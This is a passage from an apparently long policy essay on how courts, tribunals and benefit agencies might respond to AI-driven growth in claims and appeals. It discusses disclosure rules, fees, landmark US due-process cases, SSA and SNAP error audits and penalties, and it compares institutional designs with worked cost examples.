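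mySociety, a British civic technology charity, distinguishes requests by who benefits from them. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), it contrasts a pothole report, which helps everyone on the road, with a planning dispute, in which one side's success is the other's failure. A benefit claim mainly helps the claimant. If more eligible people claim, mySociety expects governments to face a choice between paying for more provision and finding new ways to ration it. An appeal against a wrong refusal resembles the benefit claim, but it can also help others if it reveals an error that the agency then corrects.

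### What adjudicators have tried

Many adjudicators have started by requiring people to disclose their use of AI. The Fair Work Commission's rules took effect on 20 October 2026. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* explains that anyone who uses AI for more than spelling and grammar must say so, describe how they used it and confirm that a person has checked the facts and citations. Witness statements must be in the witness's own words. Lawyers and other paid representatives must also link to every case they cite. The Commission can disregard a document that breaks the rules, order its author to pay costs or dismiss the case.

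It is too early to know whether the rules reduce errors. They probably won't reduce the number of claims much, because people consult AI before deciding to apply and the rules affect only what they file afterwards. Links make citations much quicker to check, but the Commission exempted people without lawyers from adding them because some would struggle to do so. Harber would also have had difficulty with the checking requirement.

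Costs orders also penalise bad filings. The Commission ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 after he used AI to bring a claim with no reasonable prospects, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026). Such an order comes only after the other side and the adjudicator have done the work of dealing with the claim, and the risk of one might deter people with good cases.

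Ombudsman Western Australia has changed its complaint form to begin, "Tell us what happened in your own words." Its guidance, *AI in complaints*, advises agencies that AI use does not matter if they can understand the problem. It also suggests giving people a prompt that asks the AI for a short, simple complaint stating what happened and what they want. This costs almost nothing and suits people who need help writing, though the ombudsman gives no figures on how well it works.

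A page limit would prevent 200-page replies more reliably than advice to be brief, and people can use a language model to shorten a text as easily as to lengthen it. The limit should apply to arguments, not evidence, since an appellant may need to submit 60 pages of medical records. It would not reduce the number of appeals.

The Fair Work Commission is also piloting early contact in disputes over workers' legal protections. Staff try to reach both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has replied, and settle the matter informally. The Commission says early results show many cases can end quickly, but it has not shown whether workers with good claims get as much as they would have at a later stage.

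Some public bodies use AI to handle the additional material. Schmitz and colleagues found new AI tools in 21 of their 84 cases, usually for a single task such as sorting public comments or detecting fake medical certificates. The Fair Work Commission is considering an AI voice agent to direct calls to its helpline. Similar tools could summarise long appeals, but an adjudicator who relied on a summary could miss the one good argument if it was left out, just as an asylum caseworker could miss a threat.

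Fees are quicker to introduce but can exclude people who cannot pay. Britain's immigration tribunal struck out 17 per cent of the appeals it closed in spring 2026 because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. The figures do not show how many of those appeals had merit.

The Financial Ombudsman Service charges paid representatives but is free for consumers. In 2024/25, representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their complaints. The service reports that this share fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of the following year and that representatives' evidence improved. The mix of complaints also changed, so the charge may not explain all of the improvement.

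None of these measures reaches people when they ask a chatbot whether to file. The research commissioned by the Fair Work Commission therefore recommends that it consider stricter eligibility checks and its own AI tool. A worker dismissed after two months could learn from such a tool that she has not been in the job long enough to claim unfair dismissal. According to the same research, the AI tools people use now sometimes send ineligible workers to another kind of claim, which has no minimum period of service.

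## Institutional designs that change the balance of costs

Page limits and eligibility checks save adjudicators time, but they give an agency no reason to send fewer wrong notices. Other designs provide that reason by making unchecked decisions more expensive to issue or wrong ones cheaper to overturn. Some have operated in American benefit programmes for decades, so there are figures on their cost.

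### Proof before a debt

An agency that has to prove a debt before demanding the money must get the records itself. This raises the agency's justification cost but spares people most of the work of rebuttal. In the example of 100,000 notices, the agency would spend £6 million on checks, and 20,000 people would no longer receive a demand for £1,000 they do not owe.

De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven jurisdictions would treat an imaginary taxpayer. A data-mining program sends her a bill and a fraud penalty without further explanation, although her income and tax were the same as the year before. Legal experts expected courts in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands to annul the decision because it lacked reasons. A German court could annul the bill because the tax office had no evidence. In Estonia, the tax office would have to prove that the decision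 was accurate, and it may issue an order automatically only if it can also check automatically that the conditions for the order are met.

A duty to have evidence protects people better than a duty to give reasons, because a language model can write missing reasons in seconds but cannot produce a missing payroll record. The Estonian rule would have stopped Robodebt from raising debts automatically, since annual totals could not verify fortnightly income. But the experts were answering questions about a hypothetical case, so their answers do not show how closely tax offices follow these rules.

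Under this design, some people keep money they owe. If the agency has enough staff to check only half the notices, 40,000 people who each owe £1,000 receive no demand that year, and the agency goes without £40 million. Each check costs £60 and leads to £800 of valid debt on average, because four notices in five are correct, so the agency would do better to hire more staff than to leave notices unchecked. But a £60 check on a £50 debt loses money, so the agency would have to give up most debts of that size.

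### Payment during an appeal

New York City used to stop welfare payments without a prior hearing. After recipients sued, it began sending them a letter with its reasons and giving them seven days to ask a senior official for a review. Recipients could submit a written statement, but they could not speak to the official or question witnesses. They got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

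The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required New York City to hold a hearing before stopping a person's welfare payments. The Court reasoned that people on welfare have nothing else to live on, and that having to find money for food and rent makes it harder to fight the decision. Stopping payments therefore raises the cost of rebuttal. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official in charge could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to state the reasons and evidence for the result. The Court thought written statements were unrealistic for most recipients, who could not write effectively or get professional help. AI tools have since weakened that argument, but recipients who lose their payments still have to find money for food and rent.

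Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed had no right to the money, some of them frauds, and that many of them could never repay it. The majority agreed that most of this money would be lost, but thought prompt hearings could limit the amount.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited this protection in 1976. Officials had stopped a man's disability benefit after reviewing his medical records. The Court weighed three factors:

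- his interest in the benefit
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The U.S. Supreme Court decided that a hearing after disability payments stopped was enough, partly because the benefit did not depend on financial need and claimants could present most of the evidence in writing. The Court also expected most people to use every appeal if appealing kept the payments coming, and warned that the money might come from other deserving claimants.

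The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed about how often officials were wrong. Adjudicators had reversed 58.6 per cent of decisions appealed after an internal review, but only 3.3 per cent of decisions overall. The Court gave little weight to either figure, partly because claimants could submit new evidence during an appeal. The figures also don't show how many unchallenged decisions were wrong.

When the Social Security Administration (SSA) stops someone's disability payments on medical grounds, that person can choose to keep receiving them during the first two stages of appeal. The Court did not require this, but Congress has since provided it by statute. People who lose must repay the money, but the SSA (2023) tells its staff that no debt exists until the appeals are over.

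This protection is expensive. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation During the Appeals Process for Medical Cessations* (2017) covers 61,488 people whose appeals reached a judge between October 2013 and July 2016. Judges upheld the decision to stop payments in 49,227 cases, or about 80 per cent. The agency had overpaid people who lost their appeals by an estimated $682.5 million, or about $15,400 for each person overpaid. By August 2016 it had collected only 2 to 4 per cent of this, though it was still trying to collect much of the rest.

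These figures support both Justice Black's prediction and the majority's answer to it. The average appeal took more than two years. If the SSA had met its own targets, which total 394 days, it would have avoided about $336 million, or nearly half, of the overpayments.

A later audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation for Disability Beneficiaries* (2023), puts the overpayments at about $2.7 billion for appeals decided in the four years to February 2022. It also estimates that the SSA failed to pay $298 million to about 20,000 people who had asked for their payments to continue. In one case, the agency had a man's completed forms ten days after the date of his notice, but an employee made a processing error, and he and his child went without more than $17,000 during the appeal.

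Pausing debt collection costs much less than continuing a benefit, because it only delays the agency's money. At 5 per cent interest, waiting 37 weeks for £1,000 costs the agency about £36. Some debtors will have spent the money by then, but others will have avoided paying a debt they never owed.

### Penalties for lost appeals

A penalty for each overturned decision would make errors more expensive for the agency. In the example, checking every notice costs £6 million, while handling 1,000 appeals at £900 each costs £900,000. Penalties would have to total more than £5.1 million for checking to be cheaper. If the agency loses 600 of the appeals, that is more than £8,500 per lost case.

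| Appeals | Appeals the agency loses, at 60% | Penalty per lost case at which checking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | £98,500 |
| 1,000 | 600 | £8,500 |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | About £1,830 |
| 6,700 | 4,020 | None |

The penalty has to be higher when fewer people appeal. Few legislatures would charge an agency £98,500 for a £1,000 mistake, so penalties are least practical where errors are most likely to go uncorrected. Appeals to outside bodies can be very rare. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that patients took only 4 per cent of their rejected internal appeals to an outside reviewer.

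The agency could avoid the penalty by conceding strong cases before a ruling, much as the Australian government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt. If it had to pay the full penalty for concessions too, it would have little reason to concede and might fight every case. A reduced penalty for conceding early would give it a reason to settle.

Who receives the penalty also matters. If the winner received the £8,500 and had the £1,000 debt cancelled, someone with a 10 per cent chance of winning would gain £950 on average from an appeal that costs £400, so people would file many weak appeals. Paying the penalty to the tribunal would give it a financial interest in ruling against the agency. The general treasury is a safer recipient, provided the penalty comes out of a budget that the agency's managers care about.

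### Default rulings and funded advice

A default ruling penalizes a decision-maker for withholding its file, but only if the ruling takes effect, and platforms can ignore the rulings of Europe's dispute bodies. If those rulings were binding, a platform that wanted to keep an account suspended would have to send the dispute body the post that led to the suspension.

Binding defaults would restore some harmful accounts. If about two-thirds of the suspensions decided by default were justified, as the reviewed cases suggest, two justly suspended accounts would return for each wrongly suspended one. A final warning would reduce the number restored, and the platform could have an account suspended again by sending the post later. Cases involving serious threats or child abuse should be exempt. Binding defaults suit benefit cases better than content moderation, because a wrong payment costs taxpayers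 money, while a restored scam account can harm people outside the dispute.

Funded advice directly reduces the cost of rebuttal. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court let recipients bring a lawyer but did not oblige the city to provide one, although it quoted the observation that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". Someone who receives a wrong notice for £1,000 may put her chance of winning at 30 per cent and decide not to spend £400 on an appeal. An adviser who recognises the error might raise her estimate to 60 per cent and cut her costs to £100. Advisers can also tell people with hopeless cases not to appeal, which saves the adjudicator work.

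If advice cost £150 per person, advising all 100,000 recipients would cost £15 million, two and a half times as much as checking the notices. Advice is better value when a case also helps other people. The two Robodebt cases that Victoria Legal Aid took to court helped everyone with an averaged debt. But its lawyers probably didn't choose those cases at random, so the result doesn't show what help with an ordinary appeal is worth.

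### Facts linked to the file

A rule could also require agencies to link each fact in a refusal letter to a document in the file. If a letter contains 15 facts and finding the source of each takes five minutes, checking them all takes 75 minutes. If links cut this to one minute each, the total falls to 15 minutes. Under such a rule, Kémy Adé's immigration officer would have had trouble finding a document in her application to support the claim that she wired control panels.

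Links can also make wrong statements more persuasive, as citations did in the experiment with physicians. And the linked document may be wrong. Aisha's bank could have linked her debt ratio to the record with the outdated car loan, but she would have recognised the mistake at once. The links should therefore go to the people affected as well as to officials, because those people know things about their own lives that officials do not.

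A letter can link every sentence correctly to the file and still leave out evidence in the person's favour. The letter refusing Lena's unemployment claim, for example, might never mention her texts to her supervisor. Software could automatically list the documents in the file that the letter does not cite, which would make such gaps easier to notice.

### No new reasons on appeal

American federal courts limit when an agency can give its reasons. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order against managers who had bought shares in their own company while it was reorganising. The Court held that a court must judge such an order on the grounds the Commission relied on when it acted, even if the Commission might have made other findings that would have justified the order. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations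 of Chenery*, points out that courts are more lenient with legislatures and lower courts, whose laws and judgments they can uphold for different reasons.

The *Chenery* rule makes rebuttal easier because the person affected can answer the agency's reasons without guessing what it will argue next. It also gives the agency a reason to work out its position before it sends its decision letter.

*Chenery* shows that an agency's decision can survive a successful challenge. The managers won in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1943, and the case went back to the Commission, which rewrote its reasons and reached the same result. The Court upheld the new order in 1947. With a language model, an agency could rewrite its reasons in seconds.

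The rule controls when the agency gives its reasons but doesn't ensure that they are the real ones. The official who suspected Lena of wanting a summer on benefits could send the model's draft with the refusal, and a court would treat the draft as the grounds of the decision. The rule would only stop the official from adding another justification later.

*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule's absolute ban on later reasons goes too far, because accepting them is sometimes sensible. For example, someone may have applied after a strict deadline but received a refusal letter that gives only a different, mistaken reason. Annulling the refusal would make both sides repeat the process, probably with the same result.

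In Dutch tax procedure, De Bellis explains, taxpayers must object to the tax authority before going to court, and the authority can correct its reasoning when it reconsiders the case. As a compromise, other agencies could likewise add reasons at internal review but not afterwards. If their reasons failed before an adjudicator, the adjudicator could decide the case instead of sending it back.

### A short list of decisive grounds

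If agencies cannot add reasons later, they may put every possible reason in the first letter. A limit on the number of grounds would prevent this. The agency would have to name, say, up to three decisive grounds, and it would lose if the person affected rebutted them.

Limiting the number of grounds for a refusal matters most when each ground is sufficient by itself, because the person then has to rebut all of them. Suppose she has an 80 per cent chance of rebutting each ground, independently of the others. Her chance of rebutting all of them is about 3.5 per cent with 15 grounds (0.8^15) and about 51 per cent with three (0.8^3). If the refusal depends on every ground being correct, she needs to rebut only one, but a shorter list still makes the weak one easier to find.

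Some people would win even though they fail a requirement the agency left out. This may be acceptable for a small benefit but not for a pilot's licence. The agency could be allowed to make a new decision if it discovers facts it could not have known before, but not if it merely thinks of another argument.

There is little direct evidence on how such a limit would work, but a related one applies to government auditors who examine refused unemployment claims in the United States. They investigate only the type of issue that led to the refusal, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *PIIA 2024 Methodology and Program Description*. If a state refused Lena's claim because she quit her job, the auditors would not check whether she had earned enough to qualify. Auditors can therefore work with a restricted set of grounds, though they may classify a refusal as wrong when the person was ineligible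 for another reason.

### One ruling for many people

A £400 appeal that corrects a £1,000 error is much better value if it also corrects the same error for other people. Publishing rulings is the cheapest way to achieve this, and the Australian tribunal must now publish its significant ones. But a published ruling helps only people who hear about it while they can still appeal.

A test case can produce a ruling that applies to everyone, unless the agency concedes first. *Goldberg* had 20 named plaintiffs. New York restored payments to one of them, Juan DeJesus, the day after he filed his complaint, and most of the others got their payments back or received a hearing while the case continued. A single plaintiff's case might have become moot, but several of the 20 still had unsettled disputes, so the Court could rule on the procedure.

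Class actions also spread the cost. If 20,000 people each spend £400 on an appeal, they spend £8 million. A joint action that costs £2 million works out at £100 each. De Bellis finds that legal systems differ considerably on whether groups can sue over an algorithm. A joint case works best for a shared question, such as whether the law allows income averaging. It cannot easily establish what each person earned in each fortnight, but if the court rejects the method, the agency has to find better evidence for each debt or drop it. These cases can take years, as the Robodebt class action did.

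A duty to reopen similar cases would help people who never appealed or sued. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that an impartial review should be able to correct the rules as well as the individual result. Suppose one appeal shows that a faulty data match caused 20,000 wrong notices. If the agency then had to review the others, it might have to cancel £20 million in debts. That would give it a strong reason to check its data beforehand, but also to concede the appeal before anyone ruled on it. The duty should therefore begin when the agency learns of a common fault, whether from a ruling, a concession or its own staff.

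The first ruling may be wrong, as the Australian tribunal's ruling on how to count income was. While a ruling is under appeal, the agency could stop collecting similar debts without cancelling them. This would cause some delay, but the agency would not have to undo thousands of decisions if it won.

Outsiders also need a way to see whether the agency has acted. The Administrative Justice Council sees the rulings of Britain's tribunals as a way to test and improve departments' decisions, and it recommends faster feedback and public reporting for the tribunals. Such reports could show how often a department loses on the same point and how many other cases it has reopened.

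### Random audits

All these rulings still depend on somebody bringing a challenge. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen notices would cost £60,000, at £60 per check, and would find about 200 errors no matter who appealed. An auditor who found 200 errors could be 95 per cent confident that between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent of all the notices were wrong.

The audit could also be the basis for a penalty. To make checking worthwhile in the example, the agency would have to pay another £5.1 million for its errors. That is £255 for each of an estimated 20,000 wrong notices, compared with £8,500 for each lost appeal. The agency could not reduce this penalty by discouraging appeals or conceding the few that people made.

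The United States already audits refused unemployment claims in this way. According to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke 2025), a report for a workers' rights organisation, auditors examine at least 150 refusals of each of three types in every state each year. They interview people again and collect new information instead of relying on the file. Over ten years, between 9 and 19 per cent of refusals turned out to be wrong. In 2023, 11.3 per cent of refusals for insufficient earnings were wrong, or about 161,000 nationally, including some that the states had already corrected.

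The audits also help identify the causes of errors, which an overturn rate cannot do. In Georgia, almost 35 per cent of refusals for insufficient earnings were wrong, and incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors. In California, auditors found an error in 97 per cent of these refusals, but only about a quarter were wrong. Most of the other errors were failures to follow the procedure for considering a worker's more recent wages. Georgia would gain most from better wage data, while California also needs to fix its procedure.

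But the audits have not reduced the error rates much. O'Rourke reports that the national rates for all three types have mostly stayed between 10 and 15 per cent since 2011. After an audit identifies what is wrong, a state may still find it cheaper to do nothing.

### What happens when audits carry penalties

The American food stamp programme, SNAP, combines audits with penalties. The federal government pays for the benefits and the states decide who gets them. States review about 50,000 case files a year, and federal officials recheck about half of them, according to FOX 4 News' *FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits*. When a state finds an error, it has to repay the household or recover the excess. The federal agriculture department announced a payment error rate of 10.62 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year (USDA, 2026).

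Under a law passed in 2025, states with high error rates will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of SNAP benefits. Iowa HHS's *Iowa's SNAP Error Rate Below 6%* (2026) reports that Iowa will avoid the charge in the 2028 fiscal year because its rate is below 6 per cent. The state credits clearer policies, staff training and better case reviews. This is not yet evidence that the penalty works, because the law passed near the end of the year that these figures cover, according to *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026), a statement by APHSA, the association of state welfare agencies.

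The penalty is seriously flawed because it counts wrong payments but not wrong refusals. A state that refused every application would have a payment error rate of zero, as the anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2026) explains. A state with a low payment error rate can still do badly on a separate audit of refusals and terminations, which carries no comparable financial penalty. The overall error rate in that audit rose from 23 per cent in 2016 to 45 per cent in 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. NCDHHS's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* shows that Iowa's rate was 45.7 per cent in 2024, slightly worse than the national rate of 43.8 per cent.

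FRAC treats this second rate as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly refused or cut off, but the rate also counts late letters, unclear notices and other procedural faults. In 2023 the decision itself was wrong in 17 per cent of cases. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of food stamp refusals are wrong. That figure probably comes from the same measure, which would make it much too high.

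FRAC also blames the new penalty for large falls in the number of people receiving food stamps, including a 50 per cent drop in Arizona between January 2025 and February 2026. States have begun to demand more documents and review households more often, which probably explains some of the decline. But the same law tightened work requirements, so the penalty is not the only possible cause.

Sampling adds another difficulty. APHSA warns that measured error rates can fluctuate significantly. If a state's true rate were 6 per cent, a simple random sample of 1,000 cases would usually put it between 4.5 and 7.5 per cent, so a fixed threshold could cost the state a large sum by chance. A charge that rises gradually with the average rate over several years would be fairer. The threshold can also be open to political bargaining. Grocery Dive reports that some of the states with the highest error rates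 will get extra time before they have to pay.

A better penalty would charge the agency for both wrong refusals and wrong payments, so the agency would gain nothing by replacing one kind of error with the other.

### When both sides use AI

AI makes text easier to produce, which affects these designs differently. Some depend on how many people appeal, a number AI can change quickly, while others depend on records that neither side can use AI to generate.

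| Design | What changes when both sides use AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before a debt | People can forge payslips more easily, so the agency should get records directly from employers or banks | Delay, and small debts not worth checking |
| No enforcement until review | Almost anyone can delay payment by appealing | Money paid to people who lose |
| Penalties for lost appeals | A fixed penalty becomes too large as appeals increase | Valid debts that a cautious agency does not pursue |
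| Binding default rulings | Automated requests can overwhelm the staff who send the files | Harmful accounts back online, undeserved payments |
| Funded advice | People need less help with writing and more with evidence | Public money |
| Facts linked to the file | Software can check that each link works and find uncited documents | Extra drafting time |
| No new reasons on appeal | The agency can write every possible reason at the start | Correct decisions annulled for poor reasons |
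| Short list of grounds | Little, because the limit applies however much text AI can write | Ineligible people who win because of an omitted ground |
| Reopening similar cases | Software can help find the similar cases | Delay, and refunds if a higher court disagrees |
| Random audits | Little, if auditors collect their own facts | Auditors' time |

Penalties for lost appeals need the most adjustment. A legislature might set the penalty at £8,500 when 1,000 people appeal. If AI then raised that number to 6,000 and the agency lost 60 per cent of the cases, it would owe £30.6 million, five times the cost of checking every notice. An agency facing that bill might stop pursuing valid debts. The £255 charge avoids this problem because it depends on the number of wrong notices.

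Pausing enforcement works only if the adjudicator can keep up with appeals. In the example, 80,000 people owe the money. If an AI tool lets them put off paying for 37 weeks with a few minutes' work, many will use it, and people with wrong notices will wait behind them. A quick first review would help, because the agency could then collect from people who lost at that stage, unless their further appeal raised a serious question or they could not afford to pay.

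An auditor who relies on an AI summary of the file might miss something like Lena's texts, because the summary could leave them out. Interviewing people again, as the unemployment auditors do, is slower but can uncover facts that never reached the file. An agency could save money by using software to check links and dates and interviewing people only in a random sample of cases.

Audits can also limit the delay that full checking would cause. In the example, checking a notice costs £60 and a wrong notice costs someone £1,000, so checking a whole batch prevents more loss than it costs when more than 6 per cent of the notices are wrong. An agency could audit a sample from each batch before sending the batch out. If the batch had an error rate of 2 per cent, the agency could correct the known errors and send it. If the rate were 20 per cent, the agency would hold the batch until staff had checked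 every notice or fixed the cause.
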